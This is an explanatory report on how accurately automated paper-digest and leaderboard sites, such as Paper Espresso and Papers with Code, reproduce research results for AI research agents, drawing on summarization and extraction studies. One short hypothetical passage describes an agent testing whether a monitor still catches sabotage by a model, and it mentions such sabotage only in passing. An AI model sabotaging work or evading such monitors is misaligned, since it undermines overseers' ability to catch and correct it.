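# How reliable are automated paper-digest and leaderboard sites as evidence for AI research agents?

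## What are paper-digest and leaderboard sites, and why do research agents use them?

A paper-digest site is a website that publishes automatically written summaries of research papers. A leaderboard site collects results from many papers or model reports and ranks them by score. Both save reading. In early 2026 authors were posting nearly 30,000 papers a month on arXiv, the server where AI researchers usually publish before peer review, according to Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, and nobody can follow that. A digest lets a reader decide in a minute whether a paper is worth opening. People commonly use leaderboards, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, to find the best model for a specific job. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.)

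Research agents are AI systems that search, read, run experiments and write up findings with little step-by-step direction. They use the same sites. A score that an agent takes from a digest or leaderboard is a copy of a result, and the agent's next steps depend on how accurate the copy is.

In an invented example, a paper reports that a new model answers 62% of questions correctly on the English part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The paper is the primary source, the place where the result first appeared. For other results, the primary source might be a code repository, a dataset or the log of an evaluation run. A digest of the paper might read "the model reaches 62% on the benchmark". The number is right, but the digest omits "English part". A limit on a result that is left out in copying is called a lost condition. A leaderboard site stores the result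 as a result tuple, made up of the task (question answering), the dataset (the benchmark's name), the metric (accuracy) and the score (62). If the site records 26, or files the 62 under another benchmark, that is an extraction error, a difference between what the primary source reports and what the site records. The site may also show a status label next to the result, such as "code available" or "verified", which is its statement about the paper's code or result.

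People who test extraction software usually report precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of true items that the software extracted. If a paper contains ten results and the software records eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. An agent reading a single row should care about precision, since it bears on whether that row is right. Recall matters when the agent wants to conclude that something doesn't exist, for example that no method has beaten 62%, because a gap in the table may only mean that the software missed a paper.

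### How such a site is made

Paper Espresso, the digest site that Du and colleagues built, starts with papers from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for papers they find notable. These papers make up about 2–3% of arXiv. The votes are the only human judgment in the process as Du and colleagues describe it, and they show interest from users who may not have checked anything in the paper.

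Next the software has to extract the text. Papers come as PDF files or as LaTeX, the typesetting code behind them. A PDF mostly stores the position of each character on the page and often doesn't record which table cells belong to which row, so a program that converts it to plain text has to reconstruct the tables. LaTeX keeps the rows and columns, but authors define their own shorthand in it, which the program must expand. Paper Espresso skips the separate conversion step and sends the title, the abstract and, when available, the whole PDF to Gemini, Google's language model, in a single request. When there is no PDF, the model has only the title and abstract. The published dataset's field list has no entry that shows whether the PDF was included.

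The model returns a structured record in both English and Chinese, with a summary of two to four sentences, a longer account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and a few topic labels and keywords. The short summaries average 551 characters and the longer accounts 1,827. Neither is long enough to include most of the conditions under which a paper's results hold, whether a person or a model writes it.

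This step is harder for a leaderboard site because the model must extract every score with its task, dataset and metric. It has to find the right table, distinguish the paper's own method from the older methods in the surrounding rows, and detect when the test covered only a subset, which may be mentioned in a caption or in a paragraph five pages earlier.

The software must also match the benchmark names it extracts against a catalogue, because two papers may use different names for one benchmark, and two benchmarks may have nearly the same name. Paper Espresso doesn't rank results, but it does something similar with topics. Each month, a model merges hundreds of topic labels into about twenty clusters. Du and colleagues give an example in which "Multimodal LLMs" and "Vision-Language Models (VLMs)" both become "VLMs", yet their table of the five most frequent merged topics lists them separately,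 with 1,345 and 1,598 papers. Presumably the model merged them in some months and not in others. This hardly matters for topic labels, but the same inconsistency with benchmarks would put scores from two different tests into one ranking, or split one ranking in two.

Paper Espresso writes each record to a public dataset and shows the papers as cards, the most upvoted first. By April 2026 the dataset covered 13,388 papers. Some sites have a person review summaries before or after publication, but Du and colleagues describe no such review and report no test of how accurate the summaries are. Readers therefore can't tell from the published description whether the error rate is low. The pipeline also skips any paper it has already summarised. This saves computation, but it suggests that when authors correct a paper, the old summary stays up until someone intervenes.

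Going back to the primary source doesn't settle every question either. *Paper Espresso* gives 6,673 as the number of unique fine-grained topics in its running text, but its table of statistics lists 6,673 coarse-grained topics and 40,565 fine-grained ones. The larger figure appears to count all labels, including repeats, since 13,388 papers with 3.03 labels each would give almost exactly that total. A program that read the paragraph would therefore record a different number of fine-grained topics from one that read the table, even if both copied correctly.

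### Papers with Code and its successors

The best-known leaderboard site was Papers with Code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in July 2018, and Meta, then Facebook, bought it in December 2019, promising to keep it neutral, open and free, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Its appeal was that each row gave the task, dataset, metric, model, score, paper and code together, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code leaderboard*. A researcher could see who held the best result so far, called the state of the art (SOTA), and click through to its code.

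Programs could also read the site through its API, which returned each benchmark result as a paper, a dataset, a metric and a value (CodeSOTA, *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it*, 2026). That format has no obvious place to note that a result covers only the English part of a dataset, unless somebody writes it into the dataset's name.

Meta closed Papers with Code on 24–25 July 2025 without notice. CodeSOTA counts 9,327 leaderboards and 5,628 datasets on the site when it closed. It also gives 79,817 as the number of links between papers and code in one paragraph, but as the number of papers in the timeline below it. CodeSOTA compiled its history from community reports, which are probably good enough for the dates. It calls the site's later tables "unreliable" without giving any measurement, and it has a commercial interest in criticizing them because it runs a competing leaderboard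 site.

Papers with Code's data remained available after the site shut down. Volunteers kept copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and part of the data, as it stood in 2021, is in the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a database of research findings. Coursera, the online-course company, reports in a guide to alternatives that Wizwand, a leaderboard site for machine-learning engineers and scientists, built its first version directly on Papers with Code data and released a second in February 2026. CodeSOTA also lets readers browse the old data, but its page *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* advises them not to treat it as a current leaderboard. If two sites inherited the same entry from Papers with Code, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

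In May 2026 Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, brought Papers with Code back at a new address. Rogge wrote at the launch that AI agents parse the papers and generate the leaderboards, and that Rogge was personally verifying the results "for now". The first papers were prominent ones that Rogge already knew to be state of the art. A week after the launch, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported about 3,000 results. By then anyone could submit a paper, blog post or code repository. AI adds the task labels, the link to the code and the results.

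Rogge doesn't explain in the launch post what the verification involves. At one minute per result, checking 3,000 results would take fifty hours. One person could plausibly compare each number with a table in that time, but could hardly read the papers to see which conditions applied.

The site has grown since. In September 2026, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026), a Korean summary of a post Rogge published in August, put the search index at more than 110,000 papers. That figure counts the papers a user can find on the site, and someone has presumably checked the results of far fewer.

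The revival also shows how quickly these pages go out of date. In April 2026, CodeSOTA reported that Papers with Code no longer worked. That was correct then but misleading by the end of May, and an agent that found the page in the autumn would have had to notice its date to suspect it was outdated.

### Why agents reach these pages first

A research agent needs other people's results at several points in its work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) divides that work into four stages: finding an idea, planning and running the experiment, writing the paper, and reviewing it. To find an idea, the agent has to know what others have tried. To judge its own experiment, it needs a baseline, the score an existing method gets on the same test. When it writes the paper, it has to cite both the earlier work and the baseline.

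Some agents start from a finished paper instead. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* tests whether a coding agent can reproduce a machine-learning paper from the paper's materials alone. The agent turns each claim into a target and must leave evidence for the targets in its workspace before the run counts as complete. In twelve runs over four papers, all 158 recorded targets matched, though repeated runs divided the papers into targets differently and varied in how closely the numbers agreed. These figures come from a digest, the short summary that DAIR.AI's teaching site shows above the paper's abstract. The word "recorded" matters because the count leaves out any claim that the agent never turned into a target, so the result doesn't necessarily cover everything in the four papers.

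In automated alignment research, research agents work on making AI systems behave as intended. The two systems just described are general ones, but an alignment agent would also need baselines and earlier findings. It might, for example, test whether a monitor, a program that watches another model for signs of sabotage, still works after that model has had further training. Suppose the agent reads in a digest that the monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, but the paper tested only one crude kind of sabotage. The agent may then leave subtler kinds untested because it believes someone has already tested them.

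A research agent has good reasons to check a digest or leaderboard before opening a paper, and the first is length. A twelve-page paper has perhaps 50,000 characters, about ninety times as many as the average short summary on Paper Espresso. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its operator pays according to how much it processes, so summaries are useful to an agent that has to sift through two hundred papers.

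These pages are also easy to search, and some of their builders now have agents in mind. SOTAVerified, another leaderboard site, is aimed at research agents. Rogge (2026), in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, writes that the revived Papers with Code should let "humans and agents" find relevant work quickly. An agent can search it with a one-line command, and Hugging Face supplies a Skill file, which contains instructions for coding agents on how to use the tool. The search combines keyword search, which looks for the exact words of the query, with vector search. Vector search turns the query and each paper into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can find relevant papers even when their wording differs from the query.

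PyTorchKR supports this design with scores from an experiment Microsoft published in 2023. On a measure of ranking quality, keyword search scored 40.6, vector search 43.8 and the two combined 48.4. Reordering the combined results with another model raised the score to 60.1. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft used its customers' data and that Papers with Code has no reordering model, and it advises readers to trust the order of the scores more than their values. An agent searching the page for a performance figure could still mistake Microsoft's 60.1 for a Papers with Code score.

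The last reason agents use these sites is that their data is structured. A program can use a table with named columns directly, but it has to interpret a paper's results section. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes an interface to the platform's rankings and recommends it for "agents and scripting". CodeSOTA offers agents a similar way to look up the current best result. Each entry in the Hugging Face interface has a rank, a model name and a score. It also has fields for whether anyone has independently verified the result and where the result came from, plus an optional notes field that might include conditions that apply to the result. The first code example for fetching a ranking prints only the rank, name and score of the top five entries. A program that follows this example doesn't use the other fields, although the same request returns them.

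## How often do automatic summaries misstate a paper?

Published error rates for automatic summaries of research range from zero to almost three in four. Much of that variation is due to testers defining errors differently.

### Four kinds of fault

A summary can include something with no basis in the paper (invented content) or misreport a fact that is in the paper (wrong detail). It can also leave out something the reader needed, including the conditions on a finding (omission), or state a conclusion more broadly than the paper does.

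Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) give examples of invented content and wrong details in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They provided five leading models of early 2026 with the full text of their own paper, which they hadn't yet released, and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words that kept quantitative details and added nothing beyond the paper. They marked eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Qwen3.5 wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was largest under one particular fact-checking method, at 0.08 to 0.13. The paper gives only one range, 0.04 to 0.13, for four methods together, so the figure for that one method is invented. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the paper used eight measures of language when it used seven, and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. These sentences all read naturally, so a reader without the paper would have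 no reason to doubt them.

A summary that omits details often broadens the conclusion too. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. One abstract in the study concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week duration and the body mass index result, and presented the outcome of one trial as a general fact about the drug. A summary of a machine-learning paper can make the same error by changing "beat the baseline on three small models" to "beats the baseline".

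Even a paper's authors can be wrong about what counts as an error in a summary of it. Liu and colleagues had models judge summaries, including ones the judges had written themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstract of the study said that these self-judgments mainly inflate scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues mark this as a reversal of their finding, which they say concerns coherence and conciseness. But their own table supports Gemini on faithfulness, though not on informativeness. Including the self-judgments shrinks the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness. The count of eight is therefore slightly uncertain, and it comes from a single paper.

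### Conclusions broader than the paper's

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often summaries broaden a paper's conclusions, using 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from general medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover science more widely, such as *Nature*. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies.

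Two researchers coded the conclusions in every original and every summary, looking for three features:

- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the result covers ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the sample tested
- a recommendation to do something, where the original only described a result

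They called a text with any of these features generalised and a text with none restricted. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.)

The headline result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range covers three prompts, all on the 100 medical abstracts, and each figure is the share of conclusions broadened minus the share narrowed. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, DeepSeek broadened 29 conclusions and narrowed 3, which gives the 26%. Twenty of the abstracts already had generalised conclusions, so a model could broaden only the other 80. Llama broadened 73 of those, giving the 73% at the top of the range.

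The table shows, for each of the six newer models, how many of 80 restricted medical abstracts it summarized with broader conclusions than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee tried the accuracy prompt on only four of these models.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
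| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Most models did worse when asked for accuracy. Across the study, the request raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9, and DeepSeek's count of such conclusions more than doubled. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they didn't test this. A third prompt, to work step by step, made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Readers of a digest site usually can't see or change that setting.

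Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same developer. With the simple prompt, the net rate on medical abstracts rose from 31% for Llama 2 to 69% for Llama 3.3, and from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30% for GPT-4 Turbo and 45% for ChatGPT-4o. It then fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because no version's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. That may be too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed 2, almost the same net result as ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly. Claude's net rate also rose with each version tested, from −1% to 11% to 20%.

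For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists write for other medical experts. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The published abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 67%. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison included no Claude model. Specialists are also a demanding standard, since, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, a university press office has more reason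 to exaggerate.

As evidence about digests, the study's main weakness is that its measure depends heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the counts down by feature for the four older models, and for every model and prompt, the number of broadened conclusions equals the number of shifts from past to present tense. In one of their examples, the summary states that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not result in significantly more". The study counts this as one overgeneralisation, the same as the dulaglutide summary, although an agent would lose very little by reading the coffee sentence and could be seriously misled by the dulaglutide one.

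The rates also depend on how cautious the originals are. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 from the wider science journals. Machine-learning abstracts are probably closer to the second group, since their authors routinely write that a method "outperforms" others. This measure would therefore usually not count a digest of such a paper as broadening its conclusions, even if the digest omitted that the method was tested on only one dataset. The 26–73% range is good evidence that the models of early 2025 tended to remove limits from results, but it doesn't give an error rate for summaries of AI research.

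### Tests on newer models

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five collections of texts, one of which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. Crowd workers who weren't told which summaries were human-written ranked the human one above a given model's in 66–90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The workers rated GPT's and Claude's summaries as more coherent than the human ones, so a summary that reads well may still be less faithful.

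Detailed instructions about accuracy seem to help these models a little, whereas in 2025 a bare ban on inaccuracies backfired on most of the earlier models. The full prompt for research papers told the models to keep the authors' hedges and not to strengthen claims. Across all five collections, raters found the human summary more faithful in 74% of comparisons when the models got a minimal instruction. That share fell to 68% with the full prompts, and to 64% when each model also checked and revised its own draft. (At 50%, the human and model summaries would be level.) But Liu and colleagues didn't count broadened conclusions, so their study can't show whether the rates that Peters and Chin-Yee found have fallen.

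Their fact-checking results depend heavily on what counts as an error. When an automatic checker could use only the research paper as evidence, it found support for 72–75% of the claims in the models' summaries and 69% of those in the human summaries. The unsupported claims weren't necessarily false, because the human writers had added true background that wasn't in the paper, and the prompt had invited the models to explain technical terms too. When the checker could also search the web, it found support for a larger share of the claims in the human summaries than in the models'. Added background is still a problem for an agent when the summary doesn't mark it as such, because the agent may attribute claims to the paper that it doesn't contain.

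*Faithful by Design* (2026) also points to additions as the main problem, this time in summaries of clinical trials. One annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55, and factual accuracy had the second lowest, 2.29. The study describes the numerical results in the summaries as frequently imprecise or wrong. Averages from one annotator on a three-point scale don't give the share of false sentences, but they suggest that a number in a summary needs checking.

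Answers to specific questions about a paper seem much less likely to misstate it than summaries are. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no invented or distorted statements, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano produced seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two. Omissions were far more common, with 67 for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A question like "what dose did the trial use?" specifies what to look for, whereas a model asked for a summary has to choose what matters. An agent with access to the paper may therefore do better to ask for the specific fact it needs than to rely on a general digest.

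### Long and short summaries

The length of the source and the length of the summary both affect a summary's quality. Liu and colleagues divided their research papers into three groups by length and had models judge the summaries. Human-written summaries scored higher than model-written ones on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest papers and 0.57 for the longest, and their lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 to 0.54. Peters and Chin-Yee mostly used abstracts, which are a few hundred words long at most, so a digest site that processes whole papers gives its model a harder task than most of those they tested.

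*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) found that chatbots did worse at long summaries than at short ones. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and a team of journalists and academics gave four chatbots the records of local government meetings in three US places. They asked for short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500, using three prompts for each length and running every prompt five times. In the short summaries, every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the human writers, including more facts and inventing almost nothing. The long summaries contained only about half as many facts as the human ones, and more invented content than the short ones.

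The short summaries did well partly because the standard was lower. Any 200-word summary of a long meeting leaves out most of what happened, including the human summary the testers used for comparison. For the long summaries, the testers counted how many facts the chatbots shared with human summaries that had each taken three to four hours to write. A chatbot could lose marks for choosing different facts, even if all of them were correct. CJR found that ChatGPT-4o got wrong or made up less than 1% of its facts, so a summary can be very accurate in what it includes and still omit half of what a careful reader would want. Meeting records also lack the features that cause trouble in research papers, such as tables comparing many methods under different conditions.

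Digest sites often publish summaries much shorter than 200 words. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, studied summaries of one or two sentences. They collected more than 35,000 that researchers had written about biomedical papers, mostly in the annotated reference lists of review articles. They then had five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) summarise the same papers' abstracts. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words. The models received a target length with each abstract, but only Gemma 3 came close to it, averaging 29 words, and Qwen3 averaged 153. The models' summaries were also harder to read than the abstracts, according to seven standard formulas based on measures such as sentence and word length.

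Lyu and Ke did not measure a factual error rate. They found that the models reused more of the abstract's wording than the researchers did, with new words making up only 33–40% of the models' summaries, compared with 46% of the researchers'. Reusing the abstract's wording probably lowers the risk of a wrong detail, but a model that sees only the abstract can't restore a condition the abstract omits. The prompt also included five example abstracts with their summaries, and at least one of DeepSeek-R1's outputs consisted entirely of phrases from those examples. Such cases were rare, but the resulting summary would read fluently while describing the wrong paper.

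### Error rates on a working digest site

*Sci-Surf* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working service that recommends new computer-science papers and writes a blog-style digest of each, covering the motivation, method, figures, results and outlook. The developers had DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model, compare 1,000 digests with the full papers and count the statements that the paper didn't support or that conflicted with it. They classed substantial misrepresentations as critical errors and problems such as imprecise wording as minor ones.

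Sci-Surf's digests averaged 0.22 critical and 0.76 minor errors when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from structured text taken from the web version of each paper. At most 22% of them contained a critical error, and fewer did if some had several. When Gemini worked from the PDF instead, critical errors roughly doubled to 0.43 per digest and minor ones rose to 0.86. Two Qwen models working from structured text made more than two critical errors per digest, about ten times Gemini's rate. Paper Espresso, the digest site described earlier, also gives Gemini the PDF, so it might make fewer errors with structured text. Its error rate could be higher or lower than Sci-Surf's.

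Guo and colleagues checked the judge model by asking three users to assess 30 digests each. The users' verdicts on overall faithfulness agreed moderately with the model's (kappa = 0.45). The paper calls the model a "reasonably reliable proxy" for human judgment, which seems fair for comparing Gemini with Qwen, where the gap is very large, but less so for the exact figure of 0.22. Guo and colleagues don't report how many errors the users found themselves.

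Other model judges' labels also differ from people's fairly often. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, gave a different label from the annotator's on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on up to 29%. In a 30-sentence digest with one false sentence, a judge that wrongly flagged 10% of the true sentences would raise about three false alarms. Guo and colleagues' judge flagged only about one error per Gemini digest, so it can't have raised many false alarms. The bigger risk is that it missed errors, which would make the true rate higher than 0.22. Their count also excludes omissions, because the judge checked only what the digest contained.

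None of these studies measured the error rate of alphaXiv, Emergent Mind, Hugging Face's paper pages or the summaries in the ACM Digital Library. But problems that appear across different models and subjects, such as missing conditions and unsupported additions, probably occur on those sites too. Based on the studies' comparisons, a digest of a long paper also deserves more suspicion than a digest of a short one, and a site that publishes its model and input format gives readers more information for judging its summaries than one that doesn't. Readers can't, however, apply the 0.22 from Sci-Surf or the 73% from Llama to another site with its own model, prompt and perhaps human review. Sites can also change models without notice, so even a direct audit would go out of date.

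### "No manual curation"

Even a single error can be hard to classify. For example, a news digest about the revived Papers with Code wrongly stated that the site "requires no manual curation". Rogge had written at the launch about personally verifying the results.

The digest summarised Niels Rogge's announcement on Reddit's machine-learning forum, but the remark about verification comes from a launch post on a different forum, so the software may not have misread its source. Rogge promoted the site in several places, including X and LinkedIn, and the wording may have differed between posts. If the Reddit post described only the automatic parsing, the digest invented the claim that the site needed no checking, though that is an easy inference to make. If the post did mention checking, the digest contradicted its own source, which is a worse failure. Only the Reddit text can show which happened,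 because a fair test compares a summary with the text the software received.

In both cases, an agent deciding how far to trust a Papers with Code score would conclude that nobody had looked at the number, when at launch one person had. The error happens to make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. A digest that reported human checking on a site that had none would do more harm.

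## How often are results copied wrongly from papers into leaderboards?

Software that fills leaderboards usually copies a number correctly but often labels it wrongly. In the most detailed test so far, a 2025 model extracted scores with 88% precision, but only 47% of its entries had the correct score, task, datasets, metric and kind of experiment. Strict marking explains part of that gap, and both figures come from a research prototype, so neither measures the accuracy of the sites that agents visit.

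### From a table to a ranking

AxCell, the extraction software that Papers with Code used, is a good guide to how a result gets from a paper into a ranking. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) describes eight stages, which cover five jobs: finding the right table, reading the cell, attaching a task, dataset and metric to the score, matching those names to existing leaderboards, and ranking the results. Newer systems use a language model for most of this work, but they can fail at the same points.

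AxCell first sorts a paper's tables into leaderboard tables, which hold the main results; ablation tables, which compare versions of the paper's method with parts changed or removed; and other tables, which hold details such as settings and dataset sizes. Leaderboard and ablation tables can have the same layout, so AxCell takes results from both and keeps the best one. This makes it less likely to miss a main result, but it could also record a trial version that scored highest by chance as the paper's main result. AxCell reads only tables, so it misses results that appear only in graphs or text.

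A cell in a results table contains just a number, and its meaning depends on the row, column and caption. These are hard to recover from a PDF. *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards* (Hou, Jochim and colleagues, 2019) tested its own PDF table reader on 50 tables with 1,063 numbers. The reader's F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 74 when it had to get a number, its typeface and the table's caption right. F1 fell to 43 when it also had to get the row and column labels right.

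Their system then looked for scores in bold, because authors usually print the best result that way. But in a sample of ten papers, only 18 of the 23 results that belonged on a leaderboard were bold. Some authors also bold an older method's score when it beats their own, and the software sometimes credited that score to the new paper's method.

The software must then match each score to a task, a dataset and a metric, which may appear in different parts of the paper. In one of Kardas and colleagues' illustrations, a score of 56.3 appears under "WMT 2014" and "en-fr", the caption includes the metric and the words "test set", and the task, machine translation, appears only in the paper's text. The words "test set" matter because researchers usually tune a method on a development set and then report a final score on a separate test set, and papers often print both scores side by side. The development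 score tends to be higher because researchers chose the settings that did best on that data, so software that reads the wrong column will usually overstate the method's performance.

The software then has to match different names for the same thing without merging different things. One paper's "name tagging" is another's "named entity recognition", the task of marking people, places and organisations in a text. But *Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that filed results for CoNLL-2003 English, a benchmark for this task, under CoNLL-2003 German. One method in the paper's data scores 91.64 on the English benchmark and 79.43 on the German one. If software moved the English score to the German leaderboard, it would overstate the method's German result by about twelve points.

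Scores also need a common scale, because some papers write an accuracy as 0.844 and others as 84.4%. Şahinuç and colleagues' software converts such metrics to percentages and leaves other metrics unchanged. A careless rule, such as multiplying every value below 1 by 100, would turn an error rate of 0.8% into 80%.

Finally, the software ranks the scores. Higher is better for accuracy, but lower is better for an error rate or for perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. AxCell looks up the direction in a list of metrics and keeps only a paper's best result for each leaderboard. If the list has the wrong direction, or if the software has mislabelled an error rate as an accuracy, AxCell keeps the paper's worst result and ranks the weakest method first, even if it copied every number correctly. AxCell's F1 for identifying the metric was only 63, so such errors weren't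 rare, although many would confuse two metrics for which higher is better and so wouldn't reverse the ranking. Kardas and colleagues don't report how often rankings were reversed.

### Early systems and SciLead

The first systems were poor at extracting complete results. Hou and colleagues' system, TDMS-IE, identified the task, dataset and metric with an F1 of 66, but this fell to 11.8 when the score also had to be right. They then ran it on older conference papers and checked the ten most likely papers for each of ten leaderboards. Only five of those 100 entries were completely correct. AxCell, which reads LaTeX instead of PDF, reached a micro F1 (which counts every result equally) of 25.8 on part of the same test set. On a larger test set from Papers with Code, its micro F1 was 28.7, with a precision of 37% and a recall of 23%.

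On Papers with Code, people reviewed AxCell's output, so these were not the site's error rates. A user pointed to a table cell, and the software suggested five leaderboards the number might belong to. Kardas and colleagues tested this step on tables that people had already labelled correctly. With the best of four ways of matching names, the first suggestion was right for 76–77% of results. The right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of results in speech recognition and 97% in a type of image analysis. A careful reviewer could therefore catch most mistakes, but one who always accepted the first suggestion would have been wrong about one time in four.

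By 2024 language models had roughly doubled AxCell's best figures. Şahinuç and colleagues built an answer key, SciLead, by hand from 43 papers on language processing because they had found volunteer-made leaderboards to be incomplete and sometimes wrong. They asked four models for the best results of each paper's own method. GPT-4 Turbo did best. When it could choose from a complete list of task, dataset and metric names, 56.0% of its result tuples matched the key exactly, and it found 54.5% of the tuples in the key. Its F1 fell from 55 to 40 when some of the names were missing from the list, as would happen when a new benchmark appears.

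GPT-4 Turbo extracted scores less accurately than the other fields. Its F1 was between 87 and 91 for the task, dataset and metric individually, 73 for those three combined, and 69 for the score. In a more realistic trial, the model processed 339 new language-processing papers and 12 medical ones without being given a list of names. Şahinuç and colleagues checked the 24 fullest of the resulting leaderboards and found that the dataset and the metric were each right 92% of the time, but the score was right only 48% of the time.

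To find out why, they examined 58 faulty results from the five papers on which GPT-4 Turbo's scores were worst:

- In 19 cases (33%) the model confused values from different tables, for example by overlooking the best result or swapping the development and test sets.
- In 18 cases (31%) it confused the result with material in the appendix.
- In 21 cases (36%) it missed the result, often while also getting the task, dataset or metric wrong.

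In 37 of the 58 cases, the model seems to have copied a number from the wrong experiment in the paper. Invented numbers don't appear among the main kinds of error. These were the five worst papers, so typical papers may have a different mix of errors.

### MetaLead

In *METALEAD*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) recorded every result in the text and tables of the same 43 papers for the tasks that SciLead covers. This raised the number of results from 295 to 3,568, of which 1,919 are for baselines, 809 for the papers' proposed methods and 840 for variations on those methods. Each MetaLead result has six fields: the task, the training dataset, the test dataset, the metric, the score and the experiment type (baseline, proposed method or variation). SciLead has a single dataset field, which couldn't show that a method was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

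Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it had a list of names to choose from. The table gives its precision with and without the list.

| What had to be correct | With a list of names | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Task | 90.1% | 77.6% |
| Training dataset | 81.2% | 72.1% |
| Test dataset | 81.9% | 69.5% |
| Metric | 78.1% | 64.8% |
| All six fields together | 46.6% | 24.3% |

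Removing the list hardly affected how accurately the model copied scores, but it halved the share of complete tuples that were right. The model became much worse at identifying what the scores measured, at least in the answer key's wording. A tuple with more fields is also more likely to contain an error. If each of six fields were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right only 38% of the time.

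The 88% for scores may slightly understate how accurately models copy them. The annotators left out human performance and any task that SciLead didn't cover, so a model could be marked wrong for copying such a number correctly. But the test is also very lenient, because a score counts as right if it appears anywhere in the answer key for that paper, even if the model attached it to the wrong dataset.

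This leniency explains why scores were the weakest field in SciLead and one of the strongest in MetaLead, although the papers are the same. In SciLead, a model had to pick one number out of the dozens in a paper, and picking the wrong one counted as a wrong score. In MetaLead, it reported all the numbers, so the same confusion counted as a wrong description. An agent that looks up one method's score on one benchmark needs the number to be matched with the right description, so SciLead's 70% precision for scores is more relevant than MetaLead's 88%, though the 70% comes from an older model.

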